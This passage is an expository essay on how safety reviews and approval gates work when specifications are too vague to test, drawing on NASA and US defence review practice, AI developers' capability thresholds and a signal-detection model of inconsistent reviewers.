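# Safety reviews before deployment when the specification is too vague to test

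## What is a review gate, and when is a specification detailed enough to test?

A review gate is a decision point that a system may pass only with a reviewer's approval. Unlike in a progress meeting, work stops if the reviewer refuses. The reviewer may be a customer, a regulator, a board or a panel of outside engineers. Spacecraft programmes have gates before detailed design and before launch, and makers of medical devices review a design before they build it. Companies that train large AI models now do something similar before release.

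The reviewer judges the system against a specification, the written statement of what the system must and must not do. *NASA Systems Engineering Processes and Requirements* (NASA, 2023) defines a specification as a document that prescribes requirements "in a complete, precise, verifiable manner". A real specification can still be far from this ideal at the time of the review, and the reviewer then has to give a verdict without a rule that would settle it.

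### Criteria and verdicts

A review gate has entrance criteria and success criteria. Entrance criteria list what must exist before the review may begin, such as a finished design document or a test report. Success criteria state what the review must find for the system to pass, such as that the parachute opened in time during the test. A thick test report meets only an entrance criterion, but it is easy to mistake for success.

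*Technical Reviews and Audits for Systems, Equipment and Computer Software* (2009), from the US Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center, gives the center's contracting officers three possible verdicts on a review. Approval means the contractor completed the review satisfactorily. Contingent approval means the review does not count as accomplished until the contractor has finished a list of action items, sometimes under a plan that the officer must first accept. Disapproval means the review was "seriously inadequate". Contingent approval therefore covers everything between satisfactory and seriously inadequate.

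The general term for that middle verdict is conditional approval, which is permission to go forward with named open items to close later. The Air Force version is relatively strict. An open item is a requirement or value marked "TBD" (to be determined) or "TBR" (to be resolved) in the specification.

A gate also needs a default verdict, which applies when the evidence doesn't settle whether the system meets a criterion. For example, a bridge's reviewers need to know whether it can open if tests on a cable are inconclusive. Under a precautionary rule, the reviewer treats a danger threshold as crossed unless tests can rule that out. If nobody has chosen a default, the reviewer supplies one, perhaps without noticing.

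### The five parts of a testable criterion

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide for AI companies, recommends that companies tie a risk threshold to specific observations, such that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. This is a good working test of precision. A criterion has a fair chance of passing when it names the property, the measure, the limit, the conditions and the method of checking.

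Hardly anyone would oppose the requirement that *the model must not give novices serious help towards a biological weapon*. It roughly names a property but specifies nothing else.

| Part | What it fixes | What the reviewer decides alone if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The thing that matters | Whether "help" means facts, plans, troubleshooting or better results at the laboratory bench |
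| Measure | The quantity that stands for it | Whether to look at a quiz score, an expert's rating of the answers or the share of novices who finish a task |
| Limit | The value at which a pass becomes a fail | How much help is "serious" |
| Conditions | The people, the version of the model, the tools and the time | Who counts as a novice, whether the safeguards are on, and what the novices could have found without the model |
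| Method of checking | Who tests, how, and with what certainty | Whether the developer's own test will do, and how much doubt is tolerable |

With all five parts filled in, the criterion might run as follows. Every number is invented for the example.

> An outside laboratory shall run a randomized trial in which people with an undergraduate science degree and no laboratory experience attempt a fixed set of harmless laboratory tasks over eight weeks. One group shall use the release version of the model with its safeguards on, and a comparison group shall have ordinary internet access. Graders shall not know which group a participant belongs to. The model passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the model group's completion rate minus the comparison group's is below 10 percentage points.

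Trials of roughly this kind are feasible. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes one, a randomized trial of novices in a physical laboratory with independent adjudication. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. They call it the largest public trial of its type. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and the researchers describe them as short, as pilots with ten or fewer participants, or both.

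The size of the trial determines whether it can test the limit. Suppose each group has $n$ people and a share $p$ of them complete the tasks. The confidence interval for the difference then extends about $1.96\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$ on either side of the observed difference. With $p = 0.3$ and five people per group, that is roughly 57 percentage points (the approximation is crude for so few people), so the trial could not distinguish a harmless model from one that doubles the novices' success. With 162 people per group, it is just under 10 points. Even then, a model that gives no help would pass only about half the time, because the observed difference is as likely to fall above zero as below it. To give the harmless model an 80% chance of passing a 10-point limit, the laboratory needs about 330 people per group, or 660 in total.

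Engineers in other fields make the same demands in general terms. The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), tells writers to set measurable targets, give each quantity a range of values and state conditions explicitly. It also tells them to avoid the word "not", and the checklist in NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement* likewise recommends positive wording. Negative wording is a problem in the weapon sentence because testers could never finish checking a "must not" that covers every possible conversation, but they could finish a trial that sets a maximum acceptable result.

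For medical devices, a version of the demand is binding. ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in that industry, calls the requirements from which a design starts "design inputs". A speaker in a webinar from the software company Jama Software explained that, under clause 7.3.3, these inputs must be complete and unambiguous, must not conflict with one another, and must be "able to be verified or validated". According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, the 2016 edition added the part about verification, while the previous edition already asked for complete, consistent and unambiguous inputs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since incorporated the 2016 edition into its device rules by reference, as AABB's *FDA Implements Quality Management System Regulation for Medical Devices* (2026) reports, and FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation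 (QMSR)* dates the matching change in inspections to 2 February 2026. GHTF (1999), an international task force on device regulation, had already laid down that design control begins with developing and approving design inputs, so on paper, at least, a device maker should not reach a later review with nothing written.

The words about conflict concern requirements taken together. For example, another requirement might require the same AI model to answer undergraduate microbiology questions in full. Even if each requirement can be tested alone, the reviewer still has to decide which takes priority when they conflict.

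### How AI developers phrase the criterion

AI developers write their versions of the weapon sentence as capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it must have stronger safeguards. These thresholds usually appear in a frontier safety framework, the developer's published policy on thresholds, safeguards and release decisions. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 2026. Anthropic describes the principle behind the policy as "if-then": if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards.

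Crossing a threshold does not by itself block a release. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 of the policy commits Anthropic to at least a set of protections known as ASL-3 once a model reaches the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. These protections include automated classifiers that guard the model, limits on access, and security controls.

The web page *CB Threat Models* reproduces Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. The threshold covers a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. This improves on the weapon sentence because it specifies a population to test, but it doesn't specify the measure, the limit or the method of checking.

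### Five ways to fall short

A criterion can fail to be testable for five different reasons, and the repairs have little in common.

A requirement may be missing from the specification altogether. If nobody wrote one about weapons, no test will fail and the gap won't appear in any report. NASA has its engineers go through a list of areas, including safety and security, and ask whether they have overlooked any. The list has to come from outside the specification, because a reader who checks only the written requirements won't notice that one is missing.

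In other cases, the specification includes the necessary sentence, but its words are too vague to test. NASA's list of unverifiable terms includes "robust", "adequate" and "safe". INCOSE warns against "significant" and "reasonable", and the same objection applies to "significantly help". Vague terms are often easy to rewrite. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic issued a clearer definition of its threshold for AI research ability after readers questioned the wording.

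Some vagueness is deliberate, though, because it leaves the judgement to the reviewer. The UK government offers "as low as reasonably practicable" as a possible standard for accepting risk, even though the phrase breaks INCOSE's rules twice. This can work when reviewers have earlier cases to compare, but they have few for a new kind of system.

In a third case, the wording is clear but the limit is not set, as in "less than TBD percentage points above the comparison group". NASA advises writers to replace the TBD with a best estimate marked TBR (to be resolved), and to give the reasoning, the steps needed to resolve it, the person responsible and a date. In the weapon example, research can inform the limit but no experiment can determine it, because somebody with authority has to decide how much added risk is tolerable.

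Sometimes no valid measure of a danger exists. Reviewers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, for example, so they have to measure something else and need a reason to believe that it tracks the danger. The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that a set of testable observations was unlikely to detect all identified risks reliably enough, and suggested that companies also consider wider evidence such as expert forecasts and unexpected findings. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* makes the narrower objection that benchmarks, the standard question sets for AI models, do not show whether a novice can get expert-level help from a model or use it over a long and complex task. Only research can close a gap like this, and it may not be finished before a scheduled release.

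Finally, the test may be saturated, which means that systems score so high on it that it no longer shows whether they are below the threshold. According to the same paper, leading models already outperform experts on benchmarks of laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. Such benchmarks worked for earlier models, because a model that scores low does not know the material and can hardly teach it. A model that scores high may know a great deal and still be of little use to a beginner in the laboratory, so the developer now needs a harder test or a trial with people.

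### Exact, and about the wrong thing

Suppose a developer writes: *the release version shall correctly answer at most 40% of the 200 questions in a named virology test, with one attempt each and no web search, as scored by an outside laboratory.* This specification has all five parts, and any two reviewers would reach the same verdict. But the model could pass by declining exam questions and still coach a patient user through a procedure one step at a time. It could also fail because it absorbed the textbooks, even if novices who rely on it still ruin every culture.

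NASA separates verification ("Did I build the product right") from validation ("Am I building the right product"). The quiz criterion is fine for verification but weak for validation. The trial criterion is better for validation, but it covers only harmless tasks done over eight weeks by people with no laboratory experience, so it doesn't test what a determined group could do in a year. The UK government expects such gaps between a threshold's purpose and what its current tests measure, and advises companies to keep narrowing them.

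Another approach is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the weapon example, the developer might argue that the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge, that filters block most dangerous requests, and that staff would notice an account that kept trying, with separate evidence for each claim. The reviewer judges whether the whole argument is sound, so the decision depends less on any single test. But somebody still has to define "acceptably safe".

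### Why the criteria come late

Even careful teams can reach a review date before they know enough about a new system. The Space and Missile Systems Center wanted reviews to be "event driven", held when the system meets its criteria, but the same standard had contractors set the time of each review in line with the master schedule. Both instructions are sensible, but they conflict when the scheduled date arrives before the team has the knowledge the review needs.

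With AI models, this knowledge comes even later. The UK government says it is highly uncertain what future models will be able to do, and warns that new capabilities and risks can appear during development and after deployment. Good measurement is also slow. The laboratory trial with novices covered models from mid-2025 but was published in February 2026, so anyone reviewing a newer model that month had to guess how far the results applied to it. A limited release, to few users or with few functions, can provide some of this knowledge earlier, but for those users the system is already past the review gate.

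A team can decide how it will check a requirement before it can run the check. In 2023, NASA revised its requirements so that projects must place their verification and validation plans under formal control at the preliminary design review, well before there is a finished system to test.

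## How do engineering and defence programmes review a design that is still incomplete?

NASA and the US defence department start reviewing a system long before the design is finished. They can do this because the board at each review answers a narrower question than whether the system will work. At an early review, the board only has to decide whether the requirements are good enough to design from. The project then baselines the requirements, so any later change needs formal approval, and moves to the next stage.

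NASA expects a document to be at least a final draft when it enters the review that baselines it and to be under control afterwards, but notes that a baselined product need not be fully mature. A requirement can therefore be strictly controlled while its most important number is still missing.

### The NASA sequence

Appendix G of NASA's systems engineering requirements has 21 tables of entrance and success criteria for reviews. The five reviews below matter most for following a requirement, and their criteria are much shortened here.

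| Review | What the board asks | What must exist beforehand | What a pass leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| System requirements review | Do the requirements answer the need, and can the project probably meet them? | Requirements in final draft, a first division of them among the system's parts, a provisional way to check each one, a preliminary safety analysis | Preliminary design |
| Preliminary design review | Is this design likely to meet the requirements at acceptable risk, within cost and schedule? | A preliminary design, integration plans, a verification and validation plan | Detailed design |
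| Critical design review | Is the detailed design likely to meet the requirements with adequate margins? | A detailed design, specifications to build from, an updated verification and validation plan | Full-scale fabrication, assembly, integration and test |
| Test readiness review | Are the test article, facility, staff and procedures ready? | Written test objectives, approved plans and procedures, a record of exactly which hardware and software the test covers | The test |
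| Flight readiness review | Do the tests, analyses and audits show that the system is ready to fly safely? | Final certification for flight, verification and validation results, resolved failures from earlier tests | Launch and flight operations |

Several other reviews fall between these, including a system acceptance review before delivery and an operational readiness review before launch. The board does not make the final decision at any of them. Its chair reports to management, and the official with authority over the project signs a memo recording that the review was successful.

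Much of Appendix G is advice. NASA requires a project's technical team to help develop the entrance and success criteria for its own reviews, but it says only that the team "should" use the appendix, and it reserves "should" for good practice that is not compulsory. The team, the project manager and the chair then agree on the success criteria before the board meets. This lets them fit the criteria to the system, which a general table can't do, but it also gives the people under review a say in how the board will judge them.

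NASA is stricter about what a team must submit for review than about what the board must find in it. Only a short list of products is binding. A project must bring requirements ready for baselining to the system requirements review, a verification and validation plan to the preliminary design review, a detailed design to the critical design review, and final results and certification to the flight readiness review. NASA lists no compulsory product for the test readiness review. A project needs a waiver to skip a listed review, but not to merge two.

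NASA has teams track a margin for quantities that keep changing until the hardware is built. Suppose the rocket can lift 1,000 kilograms and the current estimate for the spacecraft is 800. The board at the preliminary design review needs to judge whether the remaining 200 kilograms will cover further growth, which it can do without knowing the final mass. Projects with hardware must report mass margins, and power margins are also compulsory. This method works well for mass because the limit is known and only the estimate is uncertain, but it doesn't help when the limit itself is unknown.

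### How long a value may stay open

NASA lets a project pass its earlier reviews with numbers still missing, provided it has a plan to settle them. From the mission concept review, which comes before the five in the table, up to the test readiness review, the success criterion is that TBD (to be determined) and TBR (to be resolved) items are "clearly identified with acceptable plans and schedule for their disposition". The project must have resolved them by the system acceptance, operational readiness and flight readiness reviews.

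The criterion does not limit the number of open values or the share of requirements they affect, and it does not rank open values by importance. A project with three open values and one with three hundred must meet the same criterion at the critical design review, although a board could decide that a plan for closing three hundred is not acceptable. The appendix also does not limit how often a project may renew a plan that has slipped.

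Neighbouring criteria do restrict which kinds of item can stay open:

- At the preliminary design review, the project must have agreed on and finalized its top-level requirements, including the criteria for mission success. The lower-level requirements that follow from them should be complete and verifiable, but a plan for closing the gaps will do.
- At the critical design review, the requirements and plans for verification and validation must be complete. Documents that define interfaces between parts can still have open items if there is a plan to manage them.
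- At the test readiness review, the objectives of the test must be clear, and the test cases must be consistent with them.

These criteria can conflict. A verification requirement that reads "at least TBD metres" is hardly complete, so a strict board would reject it at the critical design review. A lenient board could accept it under the same review's criterion on TBD items, because there is a plan and a date for settling the figure. NASA does not say which criterion takes priority.

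Reviewers also create open items by recording faults as review item discrepancies and asking for further work in requests for action. The entrance criteria for most of the early reviews require the team to have resolved these items from the previous review or to have a timely plan for the rest. The team must close them all by system acceptance. Other kinds of unfinished work can remain even at the flight readiness review, where the board must examine open items and waivers and find the remaining risk acceptable. Any missing numbers must be resolved by then, but the system can fly with a known weakness if someone accepts it.

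Waivers also matter earlier, when reviewers check that the preliminary design, and later the detailed design, meets all technical requirements "or has waivers". One person has to request a waiver and another has to sign it, so it is visible. A TBD can pass the same review without a request or a signature, as long as it is on the list.

The most permissive rule covers how a review is completed. If the board reports that the project fell short of the success criteria, NASA still counts the review as complete once there is an agreed plan to address the shortfall and the other conditions are met, including that any other reservations about the result are closed or have an adequate and timely plan. The technical authority, a line of engineers and safety specialists that NASA keeps separate from project management, must agree to the plan. This requirement probably does more than any of the wording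 to stop a weak plan from being accepted. NASA also requires the technical team to track trends in how review actions close, so a growing backlog should at least be noticeable.

Under NASA's *Entrance and Exit Criteria*, a page of its software engineering handbook, the panel at the software requirements review must determine that the requirements are clear, complete, consistent, feasible, traceable and testable. Before the meeting, the developers must identify requirements that are critical, controversial or in need of clarification. Software assurance staff, who check the developers' work, confirm that the team has met the entrance criteria and later track the reviewers' findings until they are closed. But this is a "maximum set" of criteria, which projects should cut down to suit their class. According to a note on the page, many projects do the design items on the entrance list only after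 the review.

### One requirement, from a need to a verified value

For example, a cargo spacecraft arriving at a crewed station must not endanger the crew. It is supposed to stop at a hold point 250 metres from the station and wait for permission to continue. No test could check the need to protect the crew as stated, so the engineers turn it into a requirement about one kind of accident: *If the main brakes fail at the hold point, the spacecraft shall come to rest no closer than 100 metres (TBR) from the station.* All the numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out orbital mechanics.

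At the system requirements review, the board can judge whether this requirement follows from the need and whether any related requirements are missing, such as one for when the range sensor is wrong and the spacecraft doesn't detect that it has reached the hold point. The board can also check that someone is responsible for settling the 100-metre figure by a set date. It can't judge whether the spacecraft will comply, because the spacecraft doesn't exist yet and the method for checking compliance is still provisional. It also can't judge very well whether 100 metres is the right distance, because that depends on how much risk the station's operator will tolerate.

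By the preliminary design review there is a design with backup thrusters, and the engineers can calculate. If the spacecraft is moving at speed $v$, the backup system takes time $t$ to notice the failure and fire, the thrusters slow the spacecraft at a rate $a$, and the position could be wrong by $e$, then the closest it comes to the station is

$$d = 250 - \left(vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e\right).$$

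With $v = 1$ metre per second, $t = 20$ seconds, $a = 0.01$ metres per second squared and $e = 15$ metres, the spacecraft uses up 85 metres and stops 165 metres away, with 65 metres to spare. The board can judge whether the formula covers the right failure, whether the inputs are plausible, and whether the verification plan would measure each input. It has to trust the inputs themselves, because nobody has built the thrusters.

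Before the next review, the spacecraft gets 25% heavier, so the same thrusters slow it at only 0.008 metres per second squared, and the distance at rest falls to 152.5 metres. The station's operator also settles the limit at 120 metres, which removes the TBR. At the critical design review, the margin is 32.5 metres, down from 65. The board can judge whether that is adequate for a design about to go into fabrication, and it can look at drawings and part lists. The delay of 20 seconds is still an estimate.

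The test readiness review covers only the test, so nobody learns anything about the spacecraft from a pass. The board asks whether the test stand can measure thrust accurately enough, whether the software is the version that will fly, and whether the staff know what to do if a valve sticks. When the team runs the tests, the thrust is as predicted but the delay is 26 seconds. The spacecraft would stop 146.5 metres away, which meets the requirement with 26.5 metres to spare.

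If the operator had not yet settled the limit, NASA's criterion for open items would still have allowed the test to go ahead with a plan and a date for the missing number. The team would then have known the result, 146.5 metres, while the limit was still under discussion. If the operator had been leaning towards 150, there would have been a strong temptation to find that 145 was safe enough. It might have been, but a limit chosen after the measurement is weak evidence of safety, even if everyone involved is honest. NASA's criteria don't clearly rule out setting a limit this way.

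At the flight readiness review, the board has a limit, a result and a record of how the team got from one to the other, so it can decide whether the spacecraft meets the requirement. The 146.5 metres is still a calculation from measured inputs, because no laboratory can stage the whole approach. If nobody asked about the range sensor at the requirements review, the spacecraft might pass everything and still be dangerous.

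NASA also holds a critical event readiness review during the flight, before a manoeuvre that the mission depends on. The project must have resolved any TBD or TBR that relates to the event. A first arrival at a crewed station would be one example. By then the controllers have seen the thrusters work in space and can put real values into the formula.

### Reviewing hazards in phases

The weak point in this example is a missing requirement. NASA's safety reviews for payloads, the experiments and equipment flown to the space station, address this problem by starting from hazards. A safety panel separate from the payload team reviews hazard reports in three phases, which roughly follow the design reviews.

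In the first phase, around the preliminary design, the panel judges the list of hazards and their causes. It also looks at proposed controls, but it mainly checks whether the team has missed something. In the second phase, around the critical design review, the panel judges whether the detailed design contains a suitable control for every cause and whether there is a definite method of verifying each control. In the third phase, before the payload leaves for launch, it wants evidence that the team has done the verification and that the controls work. A few checks can only happen later, such as at the launch site, and these go into a tracking log to be closed before the operation that depends on them.

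For the cargo spacecraft, the hazard would be a collision, and the causes might include failed brakes, a wrong range reading and a faulty command. In the first phase, the panel could object if the list of causes left out the wrong range reading, and it wouldn't need any numbers to do so. In the second phase, it could object if the backup system relied on the same sensor as the main one.

The panel also has a general rule for new payloads. For hazards that could kill someone or destroy the station, NASA has traditionally required that no combination of two failures or operator errors can cause the accident. The braking requirement is too weak by that standard because it covers only one failure. A reviewer can see this years before anyone has settled how many metres are enough, and I think that makes the rule the most useful part of the arrangement for designs with incomplete criteria.

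### The defence version

The American defence review sequence goes back to MIL-STD-1521, a 1970s military standard on technical reviews and audits. The Pentagon cancelled it in the mid-1990s, but the names of the reviews stayed in use, and the Space and Missile Systems Center's 2009 standard has almost the same title as the last edition of MIL-STD-1521.

The current rules are in DoD Instruction 5000.88, *Engineering of Defense Systems*. DAU's *Technical Reviews and Risk Assessments*, a page from the Defense Acquisition University, quotes the relevant section. Unless the programme obtains a waiver when it has its systems engineering plan approved, the programme manager must conduct these reviews or their equivalents:

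- a system requirements review or a system functional review
- a preliminary design review
- a critical design review
- a system verification review or a functional configuration audit, which compare actual performance with the specification
- a production readiness review
- a physical configuration audit, which compares the item as built with its design documents

The test readiness review is not on this list, although DAU describes it alongside the others.

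The defence reviews freeze the design one level of detail at a time. DAU's *Technical Reviews and Audits* explains that the government normally takes control of the functional baseline, which covers what the system must do, after the system functional review. The preliminary design review establishes the allocated baseline, which divides those functions among the parts. The critical design review establishes the first product baseline, which describes the thing to build. Years later, the system verification review checks the finished system against the functional baseline, so any vagueness in that early document is still there when the system is verified.

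A programme can review a large system one element at a time and finish with a summary review of the whole. This lets mature parts move ahead while others are incomplete. DAU warns that work on another element may force engineers to reopen a finished area, which can lead to rework and scrap if construction has already begun.

Like the Space and Missile Systems Center, DAU says reviews should follow the progress of the work rather than the calendar, so the programme should update the expected dates in its first schedule as work proceeds. DAU is stricter than NASA about when a review is complete. It says the programme should first meet the criteria and close all action items, whereas NASA accepts a plan for doing so.

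Contractors often earn incentive payments for completing a review, and DAU acknowledges that some participants "may have a strong incentive to call the review complete as soon as possible". It relies on the chair and the systems engineer to judge objectively. This is a weak safeguard, particularly since the chair can be the programme manager, who has a schedule to keep. For a test readiness review, DAU says that senior leaders may go ahead with something unready and accept the risk.

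These reviews receive some outside scrutiny. For the largest category of programmes under the department's central oversight, the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering assesses both the preliminary and the critical design review and informs the official who decides on the programme. For other major programmes, the military service or agency concerned assesses them.

### A design review in law

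Congress has written the preliminary design review into the law on major defence programmes. Section 4252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code governs Milestone B, the approval that takes a programme into engineering and manufacturing development. According to the text in PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, updated in April 2026, the deciding official must confirm that the decision took 14 factors into account. Two of these are that the programme has had a preliminary design review, with a formal follow-up or an equivalent assessment, and that the technology has been demonstrated in a relevant environment.

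Until December 2024, the official had to certify specified facts about a programme before approving it, as the older text in U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* (2010) shows. The amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Major defense acquisition programs* records the change in the section's title from "certification required before" to "factors to be considered before". The factors are still worded as statements of fact, so an official would have trouble signing the record for a programme that never had a design review. But for a factor such as "reasonable" cost estimates, the new wording seems to let the official find the estimates doubtful and approve the programme anyway. The official must separately ensure that there is enough information to justify full development, but the law doesn't define how much is enough.

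The older law also allowed an unusually transparent form of conditional approval. An official could waive the certification to meet critical national security objectives, but budget documents and performance reports about the programme then had to indicate "prominently and clearly" that it had not fully satisfied the requirements, until the official determined that it had. Congress removed both the waiver and the label in December 2024. There was less to waive without the certification, but readers of the budget also lost a clear sign that a programme had been approved before it met every requirement.

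The programme manager must still immediately report any change that alters the basis for the approval, and the official may then rescind it. This provision may be the most valuable part of the section for an incomplete design, because the facts behind the approval are likely to change. The official must also send Congress a written record within 15 days of the approval and keep records of the reasons.

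### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed

A broader reform followed on 7 November 2025, when Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the new title for the Secretary of Defense), presented a strategy and three memoranda (Defense Acquisition Magazine, *Acquisition News and Highlights*, 2026). The U.S. Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives portfolio acquisition executives, who oversee groups of programmes, authority to move money and "quickly adjust system features" to deliver on time and under budget. This could help resolve open items, since one person can now settle a value that committees might have argued about for a year. It could also make it easier to relax a requirement that the design is about to miss.

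The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) lists other aims of the strategy, including more digital and model-based engineering and an end to the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). The armed forces used JCIDS to approve requirements for new systems. The strategy would also replace the analysis of alternatives, a formal comparison of possible solutions, with experiments and prototypes. The Milestone B law already allows something similar, since early experimentation with a combatant commander can take the place of the analysis.

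Congress passed the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 in December 2025. The House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Summary for the Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) gives the act's purpose as cutting red tape and delivering capabilities as quickly as possible. Counsel Stack's history shows that the act removed one factor from the Milestone B list. An official no longer has to consider whether the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a body of senior officers, has done its work on the programme, including an analysis of the operational requirements that the design is supposed to meet. The official must still consider whether the design has had a preliminary design review.

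According to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, the Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced JCIDS on 15 January 2026, and the department issued a revised version of Instruction 5000.02, its general instruction on acquisition, on 8 April. The log lists only the original November 2020 issue of Instruction 5000.88, so the engineering reviews appear unchanged. A major programme would still need preliminary and critical design reviews unless it has a waiver or an equivalent.

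The guidance is still partly out of date. DAU's description of the preliminary design review still has participants compare the design with a validated JCIDS document, or a similar one for programmes on other pathways. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*, an analysis by another law firm, notes that some provisions of the new act take effect only after officials amend the procurement regulations, which can take two to four years or more.

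## What does an underdeveloped specification do to the reviews that follow?

An incomplete specification rarely stops a review. The board still has to give a verdict, so someone decides what the missing parts should say, often without recording the decision, and later reviewers inherit it.

Suppose the requirement had said only that the cargo spacecraft must stop *a safe distance* from the station if its main brakes fail. One board member thinks 100 metres is enough, while another, who remembers a near miss, wants 150. The spacecraft stops at 146.5 metres, so whether it passes depends on which of them reviews it.

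The contractor probably interprets the specification in a way that its design satisfies. Its engineers have thought about the question for longer than anyone on the board and can defend 120 metres in detail. A board member who disagrees has to explain what is wrong with 120 when the specification contains no other number. The interpretation that favours the contractor will therefore tend to win, even if everyone is honest.

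The test engineers need an answer even earlier. They can't test for an undefined "safe distance", so they guess that it means the distance at rest and build equipment to measure thrust and delay. If the station's operator was worried about thruster exhaust hitting the solar panels, passing the test makes their wrong guess harder to notice.

The approval then goes into the record. The board at the flight readiness review sees that the critical design review accepted the stopping distance and takes this as evidence that the distance is safe, although the earlier board may have accepted only the contractor's interpretation of the specification.

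Some of these people won't know they are guessing. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) warn that customers and developers can disagree about what a requirement means without realizing it. A requirement marked "TBD" at least prompts someone to ask for the number, but the word "safe" looks complete and may not prompt anyone to ask what it means.

### A model of inconsistent limits

Signal detection theory gives a way to estimate how much harm inconsistent limits do. Psychologists use it to study yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a word was on a list that the person saw earlier. The person answers yes if the strength of the evidence exceeds a limit, called a criterion. In the standard version, this limit is fixed. Benjamin, Diaz and Wee (2009), in *Signal Detection With Criterion Noise*, let it vary at random from one judgement to the next. They were studying memory, but the same mathematics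 works for a pool of reviewers with different limits.

Let $x$ be the strength of the evidence that a system is dangerous. It is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 for acceptable systems and 2 for unacceptable ones. Each reviewer rejects a system if $x$ is above their own limit $c$. The limits average 1, halfway between the two means, and vary between reviewers with standard deviation $s$.

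An unacceptable system passes when $x - c$ is below zero. This difference has mean $2 - 1 = 1$. Its variance is $1 + s^2$, because the variances of two independent quantities add. The chance of passing an unacceptable system is therefore

$$\Phi\left(\frac{-1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

| Reviewers' limits | Unacceptable systems that pass | Acceptable systems that fail |
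|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses 1 ($s = 0$) | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Average 1, $s = 1$ | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Average 1, $s = 2$ | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Everyone uses 1.5 ($s = 0$) | 30.9% | 6.7% |

About one in six unacceptable systems passes even when every reviewer uses the same sensible limit, because the evidence for acceptable and unacceptable systems overlaps. Inconsistent limits can double that share, and a lenient limit that every reviewer shares raises it almost as much.

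Adding reviewers reduces the effect of inconsistency. If $n$ reviewers look at the same evidence and the panel averages their limits, the variance of the limit falls from $s^2$ to $s^2/n$. With $s = 2$, a panel of four passes 24.0% of unacceptable systems and a panel of sixteen passes 18.6%. But if every reviewer's limit is 1.5, the average is also 1.5, and a panel of a thousand still passes 30.9%. The lenient panel would even look more reliable than the inconsistent one, because its members never disagree. To find the error, someone would have to compare the panel's verdicts with outside information, such as cases where the right answer is known.

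The two faults can also combine. If $s = 1$ and the developer can choose the most lenient of three reviewers, the share of unacceptable systems that pass rises from 24.0% to about 45%. The same happens with one reviewer if the developer can choose the most favourable of three readings of the requirement, which is why it matters so much who interprets it.

In this model, an old approval can also mislead a later board. Suppose half of all systems are unacceptable. If the first board had a consistent limit of 1, 15.9% of the systems it approved are unacceptable. If its limits varied with $s = 2$, 32.7% are. In that case, a later board that assumes the limit was consistent would underestimate the chance that an approved system is unacceptable by about half.

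All these percentages depend on distributions chosen for the example. Researchers also disagree about how much limits vary in the memory experiments that the theory came from. Benjamin and colleagues tested people's recognition of groups of words and concluded that the variation was considerable. Kellen, Klauer and Singmann reanalysed the data in 2012 and ran their own experiment, and *Where is the criterion noise in recognition?* is a published reply to them. The question is hard to settle because the variance in the evidence and the variance in the limits add together, so nobody can tell from the verdicts alone whether people saw different evidence or applied different limits.

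Review boards have the same problem when they disagree. Giving two boards an identical file removes the difference in evidence, although they may still weigh it differently. Having fewer limits between ratings probably also helps. Benjamin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people distinguished old words from new ones better with a yes-or-no answer than on a four-point scale, and better on four points than on eight. They suggest that each extra limit a person must remember adds some noise. A reviewer who rates risk from 1 to 8 without written definitions has seven limits to remember.

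### Accidents and errors traced to specifications

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents involving control systems for its booklet *Out of control* (2003). Inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of them, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. Changes after commissioning caused 20%, design and implementation 15%, operation and maintenance 15%, and installation and commissioning 6%.

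That makes specification the largest single cause, but 44% of 34 is only 15 incidents. They are also old, since HSE kept the analysis unchanged from its 1995 edition on the grounds that the lessons still applied. A bigger problem is that the figures cover only systems that failed. If 44% of control systems that never had an incident also had inadequate specifications, the figure would not be evidence that inadequate specifications cause incidents. Hindsight may also inflate the share, because an investigator who already knows how an accident happened can usually think of a sentence in the specification that would have prevented it.

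Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined errors found during the integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. She classed 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. These 209 errors went undetected until late in development, but testing found them before the software went into use.

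A late test can make up for an earlier review that missed something, but only if the testers know what the software should have done. If the specification leaves this out and the testers share the developers' guess, the software will pass even if the guess is wrong.

Some gaps are also nobody's fault. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski argue that engineers on complicated embedded systems, especially spacecraft, keep discovering requirements during and after deployment. A stricter requirements review can't catch these gaps because nobody knows about them at the time.

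### Projects that coped with ambiguity

Research on commercial software is less alarming. De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, studied a data processing system project that took over 40,000 hours instead of the estimated 10,000. It was cancelled after independent testers found more than 100 blocking issues. The contractor blamed ambiguous requirements.

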